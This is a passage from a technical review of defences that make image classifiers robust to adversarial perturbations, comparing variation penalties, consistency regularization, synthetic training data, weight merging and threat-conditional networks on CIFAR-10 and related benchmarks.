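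Dai and colleagues also used StAdv and ReColor as source sets for a ResNet-18. They tested it against stronger versions of both, ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255, and ℓ2 perturbations of radius 0.5. For each result, the network also had to withstand the source attack.

| Source | λ | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 0 | 86.94% | 3.57% | 5.63% | 12.62% | 3.27% | 0.96% |
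| StAdv | 1 | 81.24% | 5.83% | 9.97% | 31.09% | 13.10% | 4.44% |
| ReColor | 0 | 94.88% | 5.38% | 3.07% | 0.00% | 21.75% | 0.00% |
| ReColor | 1 | 94.13% | 26.81% | 20.03% | 0.20% | 66.02% | 0.17% |

With ReColor as the source, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, probably because a network can tolerate smooth colour changes without losing much accuracy. It greatly improved robustness to three of the four attacks, but union accuracy stayed near zero because of StAdv. With StAdv as the source, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 3.5.

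The loss used with the penalty also matters. On the wide network with an ℓ∞ source, TRADES plus a variation penalty with λ = 1 reached 75.99% clean and 15.08% union accuracy, better on both than AT-VR with λ = 0.7. On Imagenette with an ℓ∞ source, TRADES without a variation penalty reached 78.32% clean and 33.32% union accuracy, compared with 78.01% and 31.82% for AT-VR with λ = 0.1. Trying TRADES first is therefore worthwhile, at least with an ℓ∞ source.

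### Consistency across augmentations

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of each image, such as crops and mirror images. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, combined it with adversarial training and a penalty on inconsistent answers:

1. Make two randomly augmented copies of a training image.
2. Attack each copy separately with PGD.
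3. Average the classification losses on the two attacked copies.
4. Add a penalty for the difference between the network's class probabilities for them.

The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two sets of probabilities from their midpoint. The method first divides the logits by 0.5, because adversarially trained networks tend to make low-confidence predictions. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one copy and 0.6 for the other, with "dog" as the only alternative, the division raises the penalty from 0.063 to 0.098.

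This is itself a smoothness penalty, closely related to the variation penalty. The main difference is that the two images may be much further apart than any two points in the source set, because one may be a shifted or recoloured version of the other.

The full method raised the clean accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 from 84.57% to 86.45%. Accuracy against unseen attacks also rose, from 19.23% to 23.47% at ℓ∞ radius 16/255, from 25.68% to 36.87% at ℓ2 radius 300/255, and from 36.85% to 50.79% at ℓ1 radius 4000/255.

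| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with crops and mirror images | 84.57% | 44.86% |
| Adversarial, with AutoAugment | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| AutoAugment, consistency between clean copies | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| AutoAugment, consistency between attacked copies | 86.45% | 56.38% |

AutoAugment, a more varied set of augmentations, accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain under PGD. The consistency penalty added 1.2 points of accuracy under PGD and 1.0 point of clean accuracy. Tack and colleagues did not separate the two effects for the unseen attacks, so AutoAugment may explain most of that improvement as well.

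The comparison also favours the method because it uses results from the end of training, when adversarially trained networks have often overfitted and lost robust accuracy on test images. The baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.63% at its best epoch to 40.43% at the end, while the method's fell from 49.05% to 48.57%. The method's gain in robust accuracy is therefore 8.1 points at the end of training but only 1.4 points at the best epoch, where its clean accuracy is still 1.8 points higher.

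Adding the method to TRADES, which already penalises changes in output, raised final clean accuracy from 82.87% to 83.63% and accuracy at the larger ℓ1 radius from 29.58% to 48.32%. This suggests the method might also help when combined with ALR or a variation penalty, but Tack and colleagues tested neither. They generated all their unseen attacks with PGD inside ℓp balls and did not test against StAdv or ReColor. A network trained with AutoAugment might resist those two attacks better because AutoAugment shifts, rotates and recolours images, but this overlap would also make the attacks a little less unforeseen.

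### Extra and synthetic images

More training images should help if the loss of clean accuracy comes from poor generalisation, as it seems to for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) added synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. This raised clean and robust accuracy by up to 7.5 points each in ℓ∞ training, and by up to 7.8 and 6.7 points respectively in ℓ2 training. Images from diffusion models helped considerably more than those from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator.

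Better generators have since raised robust accuracy further. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10, 4.58 points above the previous record, and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. At ℓ2 radius 0.5, they reached 84.86% on CIFAR-10. They used no real images beyond the standard training sets.

These results are for attacks the networks trained on, and they don't measure the effect of a variation penalty or ALR. The best evidence on unforeseen attacks is the 180-attack benchmark, where a million synthetic images raised the average score of perceptual training but hardly changed its worst-case score. Extra images may therefore recover clean accuracy without extending robustness to new kinds of perturbation. If so, they would still complement a smoothness penalty, and training at several values of λ, with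 and without synthetic images, would test the combination.

### Merging separately trained networks

A single network has to balance clean accuracy against robustness at every update. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, instead train two or three copies of the same architecture, each on its own task. One copy trains on clean images, another on ℓ∞ perturbations, and an optional third on ℓ2 perturbations. A global network accumulates a running average of their weights:

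new global weights = 0.999 × old global weights + 0.001 × weighted average of the copies.

After epoch 75 of 120, training also resets every copy to the global weights once every five epochs. This keeps the copies similar enough for their average to work as a network. Only the global network is used after training, so the final model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
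|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% |
| Generalist, clean + ℓ∞ | 89.09% | 46.07% | 58.11% |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ + ℓ2 | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% |
| Generalist, all three | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% |

The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack. Merging the clean and ℓ∞ copies raised clean accuracy by 4.8 points and slightly improved robustness. The extra computation is small because updates on clean images need no PGD search. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where the same version raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48%.

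The paper uses "union robustness" to mean the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results, which is 52.09% for the clean and ℓ∞ version. That version's accuracy under both attacks together cannot exceed 46.07%, so the 52.09% is not comparable with the union accuracies for AT-VR and ALR.

The evidence on unforeseen attacks is thin. The version trained on clean images and ℓ∞ perturbations was not trained on ℓ2 attacks, and it gained 1.1 points against them on ResNet-18 and 5.0 on a wider network. The version with three copies also raised accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as blur, from 75.20% to 77.76%, but no attacker chooses those corruptions. There were no tests against StAdv or ReColor attacks.

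All the copies used plain cross-entropy, without a smoothness penalty. The design would make it easy to penalise only the robust copies, so that the clean one could still fit fine detail. It is an open question whether the robustness would survive averaging the weights.

### Attack strength as an input

A threat-conditional network takes the expected attack strength ε as a second input, so that one set of weights can behave differently for clean and attacked images. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, the network turns ε into a list of sines and cosines. A small subnetwork uses this list to compute a scale Γ and a shift B for each channel, and each chosen layer's output F becomes

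(1 + Γ(ε)) × F + B(ε).

Training attacks each image at a strength ε drawn from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0. The extra parts increase a ResNet-18's parameter count by 4.6%.

The headline results for CIFAR-10 are 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% under a 20-step PGD attack at radius 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for ordinary adversarial training. But the network received the correct strength in each test, and no single fixed setting produces both high figures.

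| Strength given to the network | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| 1/255 | 92.86% | 22.16% |
| 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

A defender rarely knows whether a particular image has been attacked, so the input serves more as a general setting that the defender can change, without retraining, as attacks become more or less common. Under the same stopping rule, 8/255 is by these figures a better setting than 0 once attackers alter more than 16% of inputs.

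The robust accuracy is lower under stronger attacks. With AutoAttack at radius 8/255, the threat-conditional ResNet-18 had 25.28% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 31.29%. On WRN-28-10, the figures were 24.47% and 37.51%. PGD had overestimated the threat-conditional network's robustness by about 20 points, which made it look more robust than the adversarially trained one.

The experiments included no smoothness penalty and no unforeseen perturbations in the formal sense. The "unseen" strengths were ℓ∞ radii of 3/255, 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, which all fall inside the ball of radius 8/255 used in training. The experiments did not test ℓ2, StAdv or ReColor attacks, so there is no evidence yet that being able to adjust the ℓ∞ strength helps against other kinds of perturbation.
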